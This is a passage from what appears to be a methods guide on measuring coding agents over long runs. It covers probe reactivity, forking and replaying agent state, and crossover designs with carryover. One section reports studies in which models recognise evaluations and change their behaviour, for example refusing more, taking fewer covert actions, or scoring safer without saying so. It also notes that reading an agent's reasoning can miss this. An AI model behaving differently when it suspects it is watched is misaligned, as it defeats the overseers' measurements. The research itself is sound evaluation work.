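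Order effects also vary between models. Sandhan and colleagues presented their statements in random order, grouped by personality trait, or rotating through the traits. The two GPT models produced stable profiles, but the profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed considerably, especially when the statements were grouped. A morning probe that asks the repository agent about both deadlines and testing should therefore put the two questions in random order. Otherwise an answer about testing may partly reflect the deadline question that came just before it.

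These experiments show that a question and its answer can change what comes next in a conversation, but none of them followed an agent through days of tool use, note-taking and compaction. So it is still unknown how large the effect would be in such an agent, how many merges it would last for, or whether it would persist after the context is summarised. Most of the evidence also concerns models' answers rather than their actions, and much of it comes from small or older models.

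### When the agent recognises a test

A planted task can change an agent's later behaviour if the agent suspects it was planted. If the repository agent notices that a harmless-looking date change breaks a distant part of the program, it may suspect that somebody arranged this. It could then write "some requests are traps" in its notes and test everything from then on. Such suspicions can persist, as when Claude Fable 5.2 suspected for a year that its vending business was a test.

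Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the conflicting results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that open-weight reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on their benchmark answers. But Aranguri and Bloom found that such statements made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests, and Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being evaluated led models to take fewer covert actions. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Abdelnabi and Salem changed models' internal sense of being tested and found that the effect on safety-related behaviour differed between models in both size and direction.

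Reading the agent's reasoning is not a sufficient check. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that training models on documents about how evaluations work makes them score as safer, even when they never mention being tested. A model may also remark that something looks like a test and carry on as before. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. In the running example, searching the logs for the word "test" would be useless because the agent writes about software tests all day. It is more informative to check whether its ordinary merges change after the first planted task, compared with the same period in runs with no planted tasks.

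### What studies of people show

Psychologists often prompt people several times a day to report what they are doing or feeling, and have studied whether the prompting changes them. Many studies have found little or no effect. *Examining reactivity to intensive longitudinal ecological momentary assessment* (Cajita, Rathbun and colleagues, 2023) analysed a year of data from 132 adults, who completed an average of 1,062 short, randomly timed surveys about eating and temptation. The number of surveys a person completed was not associated with changes in their self-reported restraint, overeating or hunger.

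*Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* (Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke, 2024) randomly assigned 313 students to three or nine prompts a day for a week. The students became more certain about what they were feeling as the week went on, to the same degree in both groups. Their mood showed no overall trend.

Neither study had a comparison group that got no prompts. If a single question has the full effect, three a day will produce the same result as nine, and 700 surveys the same result as 1,300. Ottenstein and colleagues also asked both groups three times a day how certain they were about their mood. The groups differed only in the number of other questions they got, including those about mood itself. Everyone in the eating study was in a weight-loss programme that required them to record their food, exercise and weight every day, which could easily have hidden any effect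 of the surveys.

Asking can also change the reports without changing the behaviour. In *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior* (2026), Toledo, Schneider and colleagues had 315 adults wear a motion sensor on the thigh for a week and report their activity five times a day. They randomly assigned people to report on either the last two hours or the last five minutes. The two-hour group overstated their activity by 15.2 minutes per hour on the first day, 11.9 on the fourth and 13.6 on the seventh, although their measured activity changed little. In the five-minute group, the gap between reported and measured activity had no detectable trend.

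Without the sensor, the drift in the two-hour group would have looked like a change in activity. The repository agent's "yes" answers could drift in the same way while its testing stays constant, so researchers need the logs to interpret them. Questions about the last merge may also be safer than questions about the last two days. But Toledo and colleagues had no unmonitored group, so they could not rule out that wearing a sensor and answering questions made people more active all week.

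The many null results in people are not a reason to expect null results in agents, because a person soon forgets the exact wording of a question, while an agent may process the question and its own answer again at every step until the next compaction.

### Measuring reactivity in agent runs

Researchers can measure reactivity by randomly assigning whole runs to have inline probes or none, then comparing the two groups on a passive readout collected from every run. For the repository agent, the readout is the share of merges that were tested, taken from the logs. The agent's answers can't be the readout because the unprobed runs have none.

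The comparison also has to cover the same moments and the same kind of work in probed and unprobed runs. The harness should draw probe times for every run but deliver probes only in the probed runs, so that researchers can compare testing in, say, the six hours after each scheduled time. If the probe is a planted task, they should exclude that task's merge from the share, since the unprobed runs contain no such merge.

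Comparing probed and unprobed runs measures the total effect of probing but doesn't show what causes it. To narrow down the cause, researchers can add runs with a placebo probe, which arrives at the same times, has the same length and needs an equally long answer, but doesn't concern the behaviour under study. It might ask, "Are you following the rule to put the issue number in every branch name?" Probed and placebo runs then share the added text, the interruptions and the hint that somebody is checking up on the agent, so none of these can explain a difference between them. A question about the number of open issues would not give that hint, so the comparison would no longer rule it out as a cause. For a planted task, the placebo would be an equally large request without the hidden fault.

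Another group of runs can help separate the effect of reminding the agent of the testing rule from the effect of having it commit to the rule. In this group, the agent gets a message that states the rule and then asks the branch-name question, with the total length kept the same. The agent sees the rule but does not have to say whether it follows the rule.

Suppose that hurried runs produce the following invented results over ten days.

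| What the agent gets each morning | Share of merges tested |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% |
| Placebo question | 66% |
| Testing rule, then placebo question | 84% |
| Question about the testing rule | 91% |

The question raises testing by 29 points. Of these, 4 come from receiving and answering any such message, 18 from seeing the rule, and 7 from having to say whether the agent follows it. In this case, rewording the question to leave out the rule would reduce reactivity more than shortening the question would. Spacing the questions further apart might also help if each reminder fades before the next.

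### Solomon's four groups

Reactivity matters most when it changes the effect of the condition. If the morning question raised testing by 5 points in both calm and hurried runs, the researchers would overstate how often the agent tests but still measure the effect of hurrying correctly. If it raised testing only in hurried runs, they would get both wrong.

Experimenters often measure people before and after a treatment, but the first measurement may change how people respond to the treatment. Pupils who take a spelling test before a lesson, for example, may pay more attention to the words they got wrong. In 1949, the psychologist Richard Solomon published a design for detecting this. It randomly assigns people to four groups. One gets the first measurement and the treatment, one gets only the first measurement, one gets only the treatment, and one gets neither. The experimenters measure all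 four groups at the end, then compare the treatment's effect with and without the first measurement.

In the running example, the morning question serves as the first measurement, and the hurrying messages are the treatment. The final measurement comes from the logs, which the agent never sees, so it adds no reactivity. Solomon's design takes the first measurement only once, and here the question is repeated every morning, but the comparison works the same way.

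This gives the same four groups as the invented example of three estimands. The effects below are differences between the groups' testing rates, in percentage points.

| | First six hours | All ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of hurrying in probed runs | −15 | +5 |
| Effect of hurrying in unprobed runs | −16 | −19 |
| Difference between these effects | 1 | 24 |
| Effect of the question in calm runs | +2 | +5 |
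| Effect of the question in hurried runs | +3 | +29 |

The difference between the two effects of hurrying (the interaction) measures how much the question distorts the comparison. It is 1 point in the first six hours and 24 points over ten days. A reactivity test that lasted one morning would have shown almost no distortion, because the problem began only when a question followed the accident on day two. The test should therefore last as long as the runs in which researchers want to use the probes.

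A small interaction can also be misleading when testing rates are close to 100%. If the question pushed both hurried and calm agents to 98%, the effect of hurrying would vanish among probed runs because there would be no room left for a difference. An easier rule or a less frequent behaviour would not help if the question still had as strong an effect, so researchers should look at the testing rate in each of the four groups as well as the differences between them.

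Interactions are also harder to detect than overall effects. With equal groups and similar variation between runs, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many runs as detecting an average effect of hurrying of the same size. A study with a few runs per group may therefore find no significant interaction even when the question badly distorts the result. Researchers who can't do enough runs to rule out such a distortion can estimate the effect of hurrying from the logs of unprobed runs, and question copies of the agent instead.

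## Can a copy of the agent be probed instead?

Probing a copy keeps the question out of the working agent's history, but how well the copy's answer describes the original depends on how complete the copy is. The copy is always incomplete if the agent deals with outside services and people.

### How to copy a running agent

A forked probe takes six steps:

1. Pause the agent between two steps, when no command is running.
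2. Save its conversation history, files, running programs and, where possible, the state of the outside services it uses.
3. Let the original continue.
4. Restore the saved state in a separate environment.
5. Give the copy the question or planted task, and record what it says and does.
6. Delete the copy and everything it produced.

The saved parts must all come from the same moment. If the repository agent's history is saved just after a merge and its files just before, the copy's history will include a merge that its files do not contain.

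*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that handles this for an agent working in a sandbox, an isolated environment holding its files and running programs. One of its three operations is the **snapshot**. To take one, Planarian waits for current commands and calls to outside services to finish, and holds back new ones. It then freezes the programs in the sandbox, saves their memory and files, and records how far the agent has got in its sequence of outside calls. If any step fails, Planarian treats the snapshot as invalid.

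A **rollback** returns the agent's surroundings to an earlier snapshot. Most outside services cannot save and restore their state, so Planarian records an action that would undo each change, then runs those actions in reverse order. The prototype does this for databases and rejects any request it could not undo.

Rollback in Planarian does not replace copying the agent, because it restores the repository but deliberately keeps the agent's conversation so that the agent can learn from failed attempts. If researchers gave the original agent a planted task and then rolled back the results, the agent would still remember the task.

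A **fork** starts a second sandbox from a snapshot and leaves the first one running. The two sandboxes have separate files and programs, but they have separate versions of an outside service only if the service itself can branch, as a few databases can. Planarian blocks the copy from using any other outside service, because the copy's changes would also affect the original.

Copying at this level of detail need not slow the agent much. When Guo and colleagues took a snapshot after every tool call and rolled back at the end, the work took 1 to 3% longer, because saving the snapshots mostly happened while the agent was waiting for the model to reply.

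Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *RippleCP*, timed a simpler method on 12 coding tasks. Their software packs the agent's files and transcript into an archive. Saving took 4.4 seconds on average and restoring took 9.7. The archives were small, averaging 14 megabytes, partly because they left out the repository's version history, installed software packages, build files and caches. They also left out running programs and open tool sessions.

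These omissions are reasonable for a method meant to let an agent resume work after a crash, but they could change the result of a forked probe. A copy of the repository agent without the installed packages would have to reinstall them before it could run any tests, so it might skip the tests for a reason the original never had.

### Putting a question to the copy

If the probe is a question that needs no tools, a copy of the conversation history is enough. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, used such copies to find out why agents keep using a search tool that has stopped working. Each agent had up to eight actions to answer a factual question, and the researchers replaced some or all of the search results with irrelevant paragraphs. At each decision point, they copied the conversation, asked the copy whether the latest result had been useful, recorded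 its one-word reply and discarded the copy.

For most agents working without help, the researchers asked these questions after the run ended, using the recorded conversation. A saved history therefore lets researchers ask questions they had not thought of during the run, as long as the same model is still available.

The copies called the broken tool's results useless 97 to 100% of the time, but the agents kept searching. After five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7% of the questions, and Qwen3-8B did so on 1 of 292. Questioning a forked copy of the repository agent has the same weakness, because the copy may say that untested merges are wrong while the original keeps making them. To measure behaviour, researchers have to give the copy a planted task, which requires the files, programs and test system as well as the history.

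Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the copies' replies reflected what the original agents had concluded. Four open models often judged a search result in their reasoning without being asked, and their copies gave the same judgment in 87 to 96% of these cases.

In another condition, the researchers wrote the judgments and a running count into the agent's history, and told it to decide whether to continue and then act on its decision. Qwen2.5-7B's average success rose from 19% to 36%, while two other models changed by about 2 points or less. This intervention was stronger than a question alone, but measuring Qwen2.5-7B this way would still have greatly overstated how well it performs when left alone.

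Forking also solves two problems with repeated questions. Each copy sees the question for the first time, so the answer on day nine cannot influence the answer on day ten. Researchers can ask each copy a different question, which removes any effect of question order.

Probing a copy does not remove the question's immediate effect, because a question about the testing rule still reminds the copy of that rule. A planted task that never mentions testing avoids the reminder, although the copy may still suspect a test.

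### Checking the copy against the live run

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found that several copies restored from one snapshot can behave alike and still all be wrong. Comparing the copies with each other is therefore not enough to check the copying.

They worked in a simulated environment where tool calls fail at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. A fixed script, rather than a model, chose the actions and repeated failed calls, so any difference between two continuations had to come from the environment or the copying. They took snapshots at 24 points, restored them, and compared each continuation with the live run.

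| Comparison | Points that differed, 5% failures | Points that differed, 20% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the live run, random position saved | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The cause was the random number generator. A program takes its "random" numbers from a long sequence determined by a starting number, the seed. Suppose the live run has used 40 numbers. Its next tool call depends on the 41st, but a copy that starts again from the same seed uses the first. Every copy restarts at the same place, so the copies agree with one another. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position in the sequence along with everything else, the copies matched the live run at all 24 points.

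Comparing digital fingerprints of the saved states would also have missed the fault, because the snapshot had no field for the position and the fingerprints were identical. Comparing final results would have missed it too, since the script repeated failed calls until they worked. Only a step-by-step comparison with the live run, or with a run rebuilt by repeating all its recorded actions, revealed the fault. The experiment involved no model, so it cannot show how much such a fault would change a real agent's behaviour. An agent that merges anyway after a failed test run could be quite sensitive to it.

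The comparison also needs a standard for what counts as a match. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) rebuilt 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, by executing the recorded actions again. With the original settings, 42 matched the recordings in printed output, database changes and final score. When they also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched.

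Most of the difference came from details of login tokens in the printed output. When the researchers ignored printed output, the two methods matched in 66 and 70 cases. That looser standard is adequate for rebuilding a database but risky if an agent will continue from the copy, because the agent reads the printed output and may react to it.

In one case, even the strict comparison missed a difference between two reconstructions, which agreed on output, database and score. The difference appeared only when Liu and Lu had both log out and try to use an earlier login token. In the first reconstruction, each login had produced a new token, so the earlier one still worked and could add a playlist. In the second, every login had produced the same token, and logging out had cancelled it.

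Checking the restored state is still worthwhile. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored AppWorld's files, the restoration at first had no effect and gave no error, because the program kept using a database already in memory. They caught this by comparing the contents. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, checks tool outputs, database values and fingerprints after each restoration, and lets the model act only if the checks pass.

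### Exact and distributional replay

**Exact replay** means that a copy given the same actions and random numbers produces the same results as the original. Researchers do not always need it, but they do for claims about a particular event, such as "without Thursday's message, this agent would have tested this merge".

**Distributional replay** means that copies behave like the original on average, though any single continuation may differ. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) defines this precisely for the environment, which is forkable over h steps if any fixed sequence of h actions leads to each outcome with the same probability from the restored state as from the original. Distributional replay is enough to estimate how often an agent in a given state would run the tests.

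Exact replay may be impossible when the model runs on someone else's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model the same requests again with the same seed, and none of the four comparable pairs of replies matched, though four pairs is a tiny sample. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Reusing seeds can also fail to reproduce a run on researchers' own hardware. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026), a run repeated with matching seeds differed from the original, so the researchers kept it as a complete separate run rather than attaching its ending to the old one.

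A copy might disturb the original if both use the same server. Zhang and colleagues attribute small differences between their runs to changes in how the server grouped requests for processing. If they are right, requests from the copy could slightly alter the original's output. This would probably add noise rather than bias to the results.

A distributional check is difficult because the live run continues only once from each point, so researchers have to compare rates across many points. In a hypothetical example, they fork each of 200 runs once and leave the copy unprobed. The live agents run the tests before their next merge in 160 cases, and the copies do so in 158. With this many runs, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 8 percentage points. The check would expose a fault that halved the rate of testing, but probably not one that lowered it by 3 points. Pakhomov and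 Nijkamp recommend fixing the acceptable difference in advance.

### Splitting a run into two conditions

Researchers can also use forking to compare conditions. For example, they can save the repository agent on day four, restore it twice, and send messages urging it to hurry to only one of the branches. Each branch gets only one condition, so neither condition can carry over into the other. Both branches also cover the same stretch of the run, so a growing repository or slower tests affect both.

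Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Shift*, used this design to study how coding agents cope when something changes during a task. They saved each agent's history, workspace, tools and settings partway through, then restored everything twice. One branch continued as before, and the other included a change, such as a colleague editing the code, a tool starting to require different inputs, or a new goal. They built 120 such scenarios and scheduled each change at nine points.

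All 17 systems did worse after the change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the unchanged branches and 25% of the changed ones. The two branches in each pair had the same history up to the change. In a comparison of separate runs, some of the changed runs might already have been going badly before it.

Both branches were restored copies. If researchers instead used the live run as the calm branch and a restored copy as the hurried one, any fault in the copying would look like an effect of hurrying.

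An experiment can use more than two branches. *TraceGraph* (2026) describes a system that detects when a coding agent is stuck and continues from that state in three ways: with no change, with more randomness in the model's choices, and with a note about what seems to be wrong.

The contrast between branches is an effect given one history. If h is everything that happened before the fork and Y is the share of merges tested afterwards, it can be written as

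effect(h) = E[Y | h, hurried] − E[Y | h, calm]

where E is the average over all the ways the run could continue. One branch of each kind gives only a rough estimate, because two calm branches from the same state would also differ. Several branches per condition reduce that noise.

The effect can depend heavily on h. In SWE-Shift, GPT-6 Astra's rate of success in both branches of a pair was 20 points lower when the fork came late in the task than when it came early, while GLM-5.3-Flash's was 3 points higher. A result from day four of the repository agent's run may therefore not hold on day one.

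The result may not hold on day four of another run either. In an invented example, researchers take five runs to day four, split each into 20 hurried and 20 calm branches, and let the branches run for six hours. Hurrying changes the share of merges tested by −31, −2, −28, −3 and −1 percentage points, an average of −13. The agents in the first and third runs had earlier written "deadlines come first" in their notes. Had the researchers made 200 branches of the first run alone, they would have measured −31 very precisely and greatly overstated the usual effect. More branches of one run don't show how runs differ, so the analysis has to group branches by the run they came from.

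Researchers can also use forking to measure carryover directly. After two days, they stop the hurrying messages, so both branches are now calm. Any remaining shortfall in the hurried branch's testing is carryover. A single run can't provide this comparison because it has only one history.

### What cannot be copied

The people who work with an agent cannot be copied. If the copy of the repository agent asks a real colleague whether a release can wait, the colleague may mention it to the original and reveal the probe. Researchers therefore need stand-ins. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, list recorded human behaviour, fixed rules and other AI agents as options, and warn that the choice can change the result. A stand-in that always cooperates makes an agent look more reliable than it is. A recording contains no reply to anything the agent did not originally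 say. SecondChance has a simulated user answer each new continuation and never reuses recorded replies.

Copying an agent is easier when everyone it talks to has been simulated from the start. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, test customer-service agents with simulated customers. They save the state of the agent, its tools and the simulator before every customer message, then return to a promising point and try a different message.

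Actions that affect systems outside the machine are also a problem. *L3M* (2026), a system that can rewind and fork agents, can restore files but cannot take back a web request or code already sent to a shared repository. Researchers have to redirect such actions before the copy starts. Blocking them may change the copy's behaviour, because it gets errors that the original does not. It is better to send the copy's code to a private repository that accepts its merges. Live websites have no such replacement, because a copy restored an hour later may load a newer page, and a saved version of the site lacks the pages that nobody opened.

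A company that hosts an agent may keep hidden memory or session data that researchers cannot save. Even on the researchers' own machines, a copy may not keep its network connections. In *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical programs, restoring a copy closes its connections, so it has to open new ones. The study compares the screen and task results before and after restoring, but notes that passing these checks does not prove the two states equivalent when outside services are involved.

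A copy that shares an account with the original can interfere with it. It may use up the account's request limit, or cancel a token the original still needs by logging out. It may also inherit the original's timers and run a scheduled job a second time.

The amount of computing a copy needs depends mostly on how long it runs after the fork. The part before the fork can need almost none. In *The Log is the Agent* (2026), forks reuse the recorded model replies and tool results, with no new calls. Every step after the fork takes as much computing as usual. On a set of airline tasks, Nakash and colleagues used 715,000 tokens for four full conversations per task, and 658,000 for two full conversations and two branches, which saved only 8%. Li and colleagues used up to four branches per run to train a coding model, which raised the computing time from 188 to 321 GPU-hours.

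Researchers sometimes need long branches, because they can observe only what happens to a copy before they delete it. A six-hour branch from day one of the repository agent's run would miss the accident on day two and its consequences. To see them, the researchers would have to run both branches for days, each with its own repository and stand-in colleagues. Each branch would then take nearly as many resources as a separate run, and it would still share its early history with the other branches.

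## Should conditions be compared inside one run or between runs?

Researchers can switch each run between hurried and calm messages halfway through, or keep each run under one condition. Switching lets them compare each run with itself, which removes lasting differences between runs from the comparison but exposes the second half of every run to carryover from the first. Using separate runs for each condition avoids this carryover but usually takes more run time to reach the same precision.

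### The two-period crossover

In the simplest crossover trial in medicine, a randomly chosen half of the patients take treatment A and then B, while the other half take B and then A. The textbook chapter *Crossover trials* explains that using both orders separates treatment effects from period effects.

For the repository agent, suppose that researchers have 20 runs of ten days each. Ten hurried-first runs get five days of pressure and then five calm days. Ten calm-first runs get the same conditions in reverse. The usual model treats the share of merges tested in block j of run i as a sum:

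share = μ + uᵢ + πⱼ + condition + carryover + noise

- μ is the general level of testing.
- uᵢ is how far run i differs from that level throughout, for example because its repository is easier to work on.
- πⱼ is the period effect, which is the same for every run in block j.
- The condition term is τ in a hurried block and zero in a calm one, so τ is the effect of pressure.
- The carryover term is zero in the first block. In the second, it is λ_H for a calm block that follows pressure and λ_C for a hurried block that follows calm. Both compare the agent with what it would have done if the current condition had applied from the start.

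The averages for the two sequences are then as follows.

| | First block | Second block | Hurried minus calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried first | μ + π₁ + τ | μ + π₂ + λ_H | τ + (π₁ − π₂) − λ_H |
| Calm first | μ + π₁ | μ + π₂ + τ + λ_C | τ − (π₁ − π₂) + λ_C |

Subtracting one block from the other within a run removes μ and uᵢ. Averaging the last column over the two sequences removes the period effects as well, which leaves

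crossover estimate = τ − (λ_H − λ_C)/2

The estimate is the true effect minus half the difference between the two carryovers, so the bias is zero if pressure and calm leave equally large effects behind.

The invented figures used at the start to illustrate an order effect show how large the bias can be. The calm-first agent tested 95% of its merges when calm and then 90% when hurried, while the hurried-first agent tested 65% when hurried and then 90% when calm. If these are averages over many runs, and neither the calm level nor the effect of pressure changes during a run, then τ is −30 points, λ_H is −5 and λ_C is +25. The carryovers differ by −30 points, so the crossover estimate is −15 points, half the true effect.

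Most of that error comes from the calm days. Five calm days can leave the agent with notes that protect it when the pressure starts, whereas researchers in a drug trial can usually assume that the placebo has no lasting effect.

The average must also give the two sequences equal weight. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026), which studies survey experiments with two periods, shows that a plain average over all participants includes part of the period effect when the groups differ in size. If crashes leave 12 hurried-first and 8 calm-first runs, and slower tests lower the share by 10 points from the first half to the second, the plain average understates the harm from pressure by 2 points. Averaging within each sequence first, and then averaging the two results, avoids this.

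### Precision for the same run time

Let s be the standard deviation of the share between runs in one block, and r the correlation between the two blocks of a run. The difference between a run's two blocks has variance 2s²(1−r), because whatever the blocks have in common cancels. Each sequence has n/2 runs, and the estimate is the average of the two sequence means, so

crossover variance = ¼ × [2s²(1−r)/(n/2) + 2s²(1−r)/(n/2)] = 2s²(1−r)/n

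Now suppose that the researchers use the same n runs but keep half of them hurried and half calm for all ten days. The average of a run's two blocks has variance s²(1+r)/2, and the estimate is the difference between two groups of n/2 runs:

variance with separate runs = 2 × [s²(1+r)/2]/(n/2) = 2s²(1+r)/n

A positive correlation makes the crossover more precise and separate runs less precise, because a second block that resembles the first adds little new information when both blocks use the same condition. With invented values of s = 10 points, r = 0.6 and n = 20, the variance is 4 for the crossover and 16 for separate runs, so the standard errors are 2 and 4 points. Matching the crossover's precision would take 80 separate runs.

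Medical researchers usually compare the two designs by number of patients, which favours the crossover more than comparing them by total observation time. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015) explain in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* that a crossover can match the precision of separate groups with half as many patients, even if each patient's two results are uncorrelated. It needs fewer patients because it observes each one for two periods instead of one. This is a real saving when patients are scarce and a second period is cheap. But researchers can start another agent run whenever they like, and they pay for every day it operates, so the fair comparison for agents holds total run time constant.

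Here are three ways to spend 200 days of run time, along with the precision of a crossover's first blocks alone.

| Design | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover, 20 runs of ten days | 2s²(1−r)/n | 2.0 |
| One condition per run, 20 runs of ten days | 2s²(1+r)/n | 4.0 |
| One condition per run, 40 runs of five days | 2s²/n | 3.2 |
| First blocks of the crossover only | 4s²/n | 4.5 |

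In all four formulas, n is 20, the number of ten-day runs. Forty short runs give a more precise estimate than 20 long ones and have no switch, but they provide no data on days six to ten. They also require twice as many repositories and starts.

### How much carryover is too much?

The mean squared error combines precision and bias in one figure. It is the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth, and equals the variance plus the square of the bias. If d is the difference between the carryovers, the crossover's mean squared error in this example is 4 + (d/2)². For separate ten-day runs it is 16, since they have no carryover bias if the aim is to estimate the effect over the whole run. The crossover wins while

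4 + d²/4 < 16, or |d| < √48 ≈ 6.9 points

| Carryover difference | Bias | Typical error, crossover | Typical error, separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 6.9 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 15 | 15.1 | 4.0 |

The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. A difference of 6.9 points is small for an agent that keeps its history and notes. In the earlier examples of how carryover fades, the shortfall after pressure averaged about 13 points over the first 20 calm merges.

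Mean squared error is also a lenient standard, because it doesn't measure whether researchers' estimates of their own uncertainty are accurate. At the break-even point, the bias is 1.7 times the crossover's standard error, so a nominal 95% confidence interval would include the true effect only about 59% of the time.

A crossover is the better design if researchers only want to know whether pressure has any effect. According to *Using the Maximum Test Statistic in the Two-Period Crossover Clinical Trial*, Willan and Pater showed in 1986 that a crossover has more power than first-period data alone while carryover, as a proportion of the treatment effect, is below 2 − √(2(1−r)). With r = 0.6, that limit is 1.1. When a crossover is compared with separate runs of equal total length, the same reasoning gives a limit of exactly 1. A crossover could therefore lose almost half of the effect to carryover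 and still be more likely than separate runs to detect it, although it would badly underestimate the effect's size.

### Why testing for carryover fails

One option is to run a crossover and check the data for carryover afterwards. Each sequence contains one hurried and one calm block, so without carryover, the sum of a run's two blocks should be the same on average in both sequences. The difference between the average sums estimates λ_H − λ_C.

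This estimate is very imprecise because the lasting differences between runs no longer cancel. Its variance is 8s²(1+r)/n, which gives a standard error of 8 points in the example. At the usual 5% level, the test needs a carryover difference of about 22 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At 6.9 points, where separate runs become the better choice, the chance of detection is about 14%.

More runs would not make the test better at detecting the break-even difference, the carryover at which the choice of design should change. That difference is 4s√(r/n), and dividing it by the test's standard error gives √(2r/(1+r)), which doesn't depend on n and is always below 1.

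The test can also give a positive result without any carryover. If pressure has a larger effect late in the run than early, calm-first runs will have lower sums because the pressure comes late in those runs.

For decades, medical statisticians nevertheless used this test to choose their analysis. *The analysis of the AB/BA cross-over trial in the medical literature* (Senn and Lee, 2004) traces the history through three key publications, by Grizzle, Hills and Armitage, and Freeman. Grizzle proposed a two-stage procedure in 1965, and Hills and Armitage endorsed it in 1979. The statistician first tested for carryover, usually at the 10% level because the test was known to be weak. The analysis then used both periods unless the result was significant, in which case the statistician discarded the second period and analysed the first as a comparison between separate groups.

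In *The Crossover Experiment for Clinical Trials*, Brown (1980) raised early doubts about whether a test on crossover data could reveal carryover. Liu and Zhang report that, in his worked example, detecting a carryover large enough to matter required ten times as many patients as detecting the treatment effect in a trial with one treatment per patient.

In 1989, Peter Freeman found that the two stages together produced too many false positives. *Testing Times* (Senn, 2020) illustrates this with 1,000 simulated trials of 24 patients each. The treatments did not differ and there was no carryover, so about 50 trials should have shown a significant treatment effect at the 5% level. The crossover analysis gave 50 significant results, the first-period analysis gave 53, and the two-stage procedure gave 91. The carryover test was significant in 99 trials, and in 48 of those the first-period comparison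 was significant too.

This happens because the same chance imbalance in the random assignment affects both tests. Suppose the ten hurried-first runs happen to have the more difficult repositories. Their sums are low, so the carryover test is significant, and the researchers keep only the first blocks. But in those blocks, the runs with difficult repositories are the hurried ones, so the difficulty looks like an effect of pressure. The ordinary crossover analysis would have avoided this error because it compares each run with itself. In theory, the correlation between the two tests is √((1+r)/2). With r = 0.7, as in Senn's simulation, this gives 0.92, which matches the correlation he observed.

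Medical researchers were still using the two-stage procedure in *crossover trials* when Senn wrote *Do not resurrect the two-stage procedure* (2022), more than 30 years after Freeman criticised it. One example is *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy*, which tested a dementia drug. The researchers analysed only the first period for a calculation task because the carryover test was significant, but used both periods for two other tasks where it was not.

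### Living with unknown carryover

Researchers who want to use both blocks have to justify it on other grounds. Liu and Zhang show that the average carryovers need only be equal, not zero. For the repository agent, equal carryover might be plausible when comparing two equally long and equally polite phrasings of a request, since they would probably leave similar traces. It is much less plausible when comparing pressure with calm.

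They also show that a larger sample does not fix the carryover test. If a participant's two measurements are positively correlated and the carryover difference is no larger than the treatment effect, the carryover test has less power than a test of the treatment effect in the first period alone. A study large enough for a reliable carryover test could therefore detect the treatment effect without the second period.

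Their calculations for a survey of 453 people illustrate the problem with ignoring this. Respondents rated their support for government spending on either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor" on a three-point scale. The two-stage procedure's 95% confidence interval would include the true effect 92.4% of the time if there were no carryover difference, but only 43.3% of the time if the difference were 0.19 points.

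Other statisticians prefer to estimate carryover within the model. In *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease*, Sparrow, DeMolles and colleagues (2023) simulated trials with a true effect of 2 and a carryover of 1 from the active treatment. The ordinary analysis estimated the effect at 1.5 on average, as the formula above predicts. Adding a carryover term removed the bias but raised the variance from 0.42 to 1.27.

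Sparrow and colleagues recommend the carryover term, which restored the coverage of the confidence intervals from 88% to about 95% in that simulation. But the term also raised the mean squared error from 0.67 to 1.27, so the biased estimates made without it were closer to the truth on average. The increase in error was smaller when a measurement from before the trial was strongly correlated with the first period.

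Without such an initial measurement, adding a carryover term amounts to discarding the second period. *A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors* (Wang, Cong and colleagues, 2019) analysed a trial in which 48 people rated two contact lenses from 0 to 100. The ordinary crossover analysis favoured the new lens by 19.9 points, with a standard error of 4.2. With a carryover term, the estimate was 24.6, the same as from the first period alone, and the standard error rose to 7.7. The estimated carryover was 9.5 points with a standard error of 12.9, so it could plausibly have been large in either direction.

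An initial measurement does not remove the need for assumptions either, as Senn argues in *The AB/BA crossover*. Sparrow and colleagues' model recovered the right answer partly because they had used it to generate the data. A third block can give more information about carryover, according to *Extension of Grizzle's Classic Crossover Design*, but longer designs also require assumptions about how carryover behaves.

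Liu and Zhang's alternative is to report how large the carryover difference would have to be to overturn the conclusion. If the repository study gave a crossover estimate of −15 points with a standard error of 2, the result would stop being significant if correcting for carryover moved the estimate above about −4. That would require a bias of 11 points, and since the bias is half the carryover difference, a carryover difference of 22.

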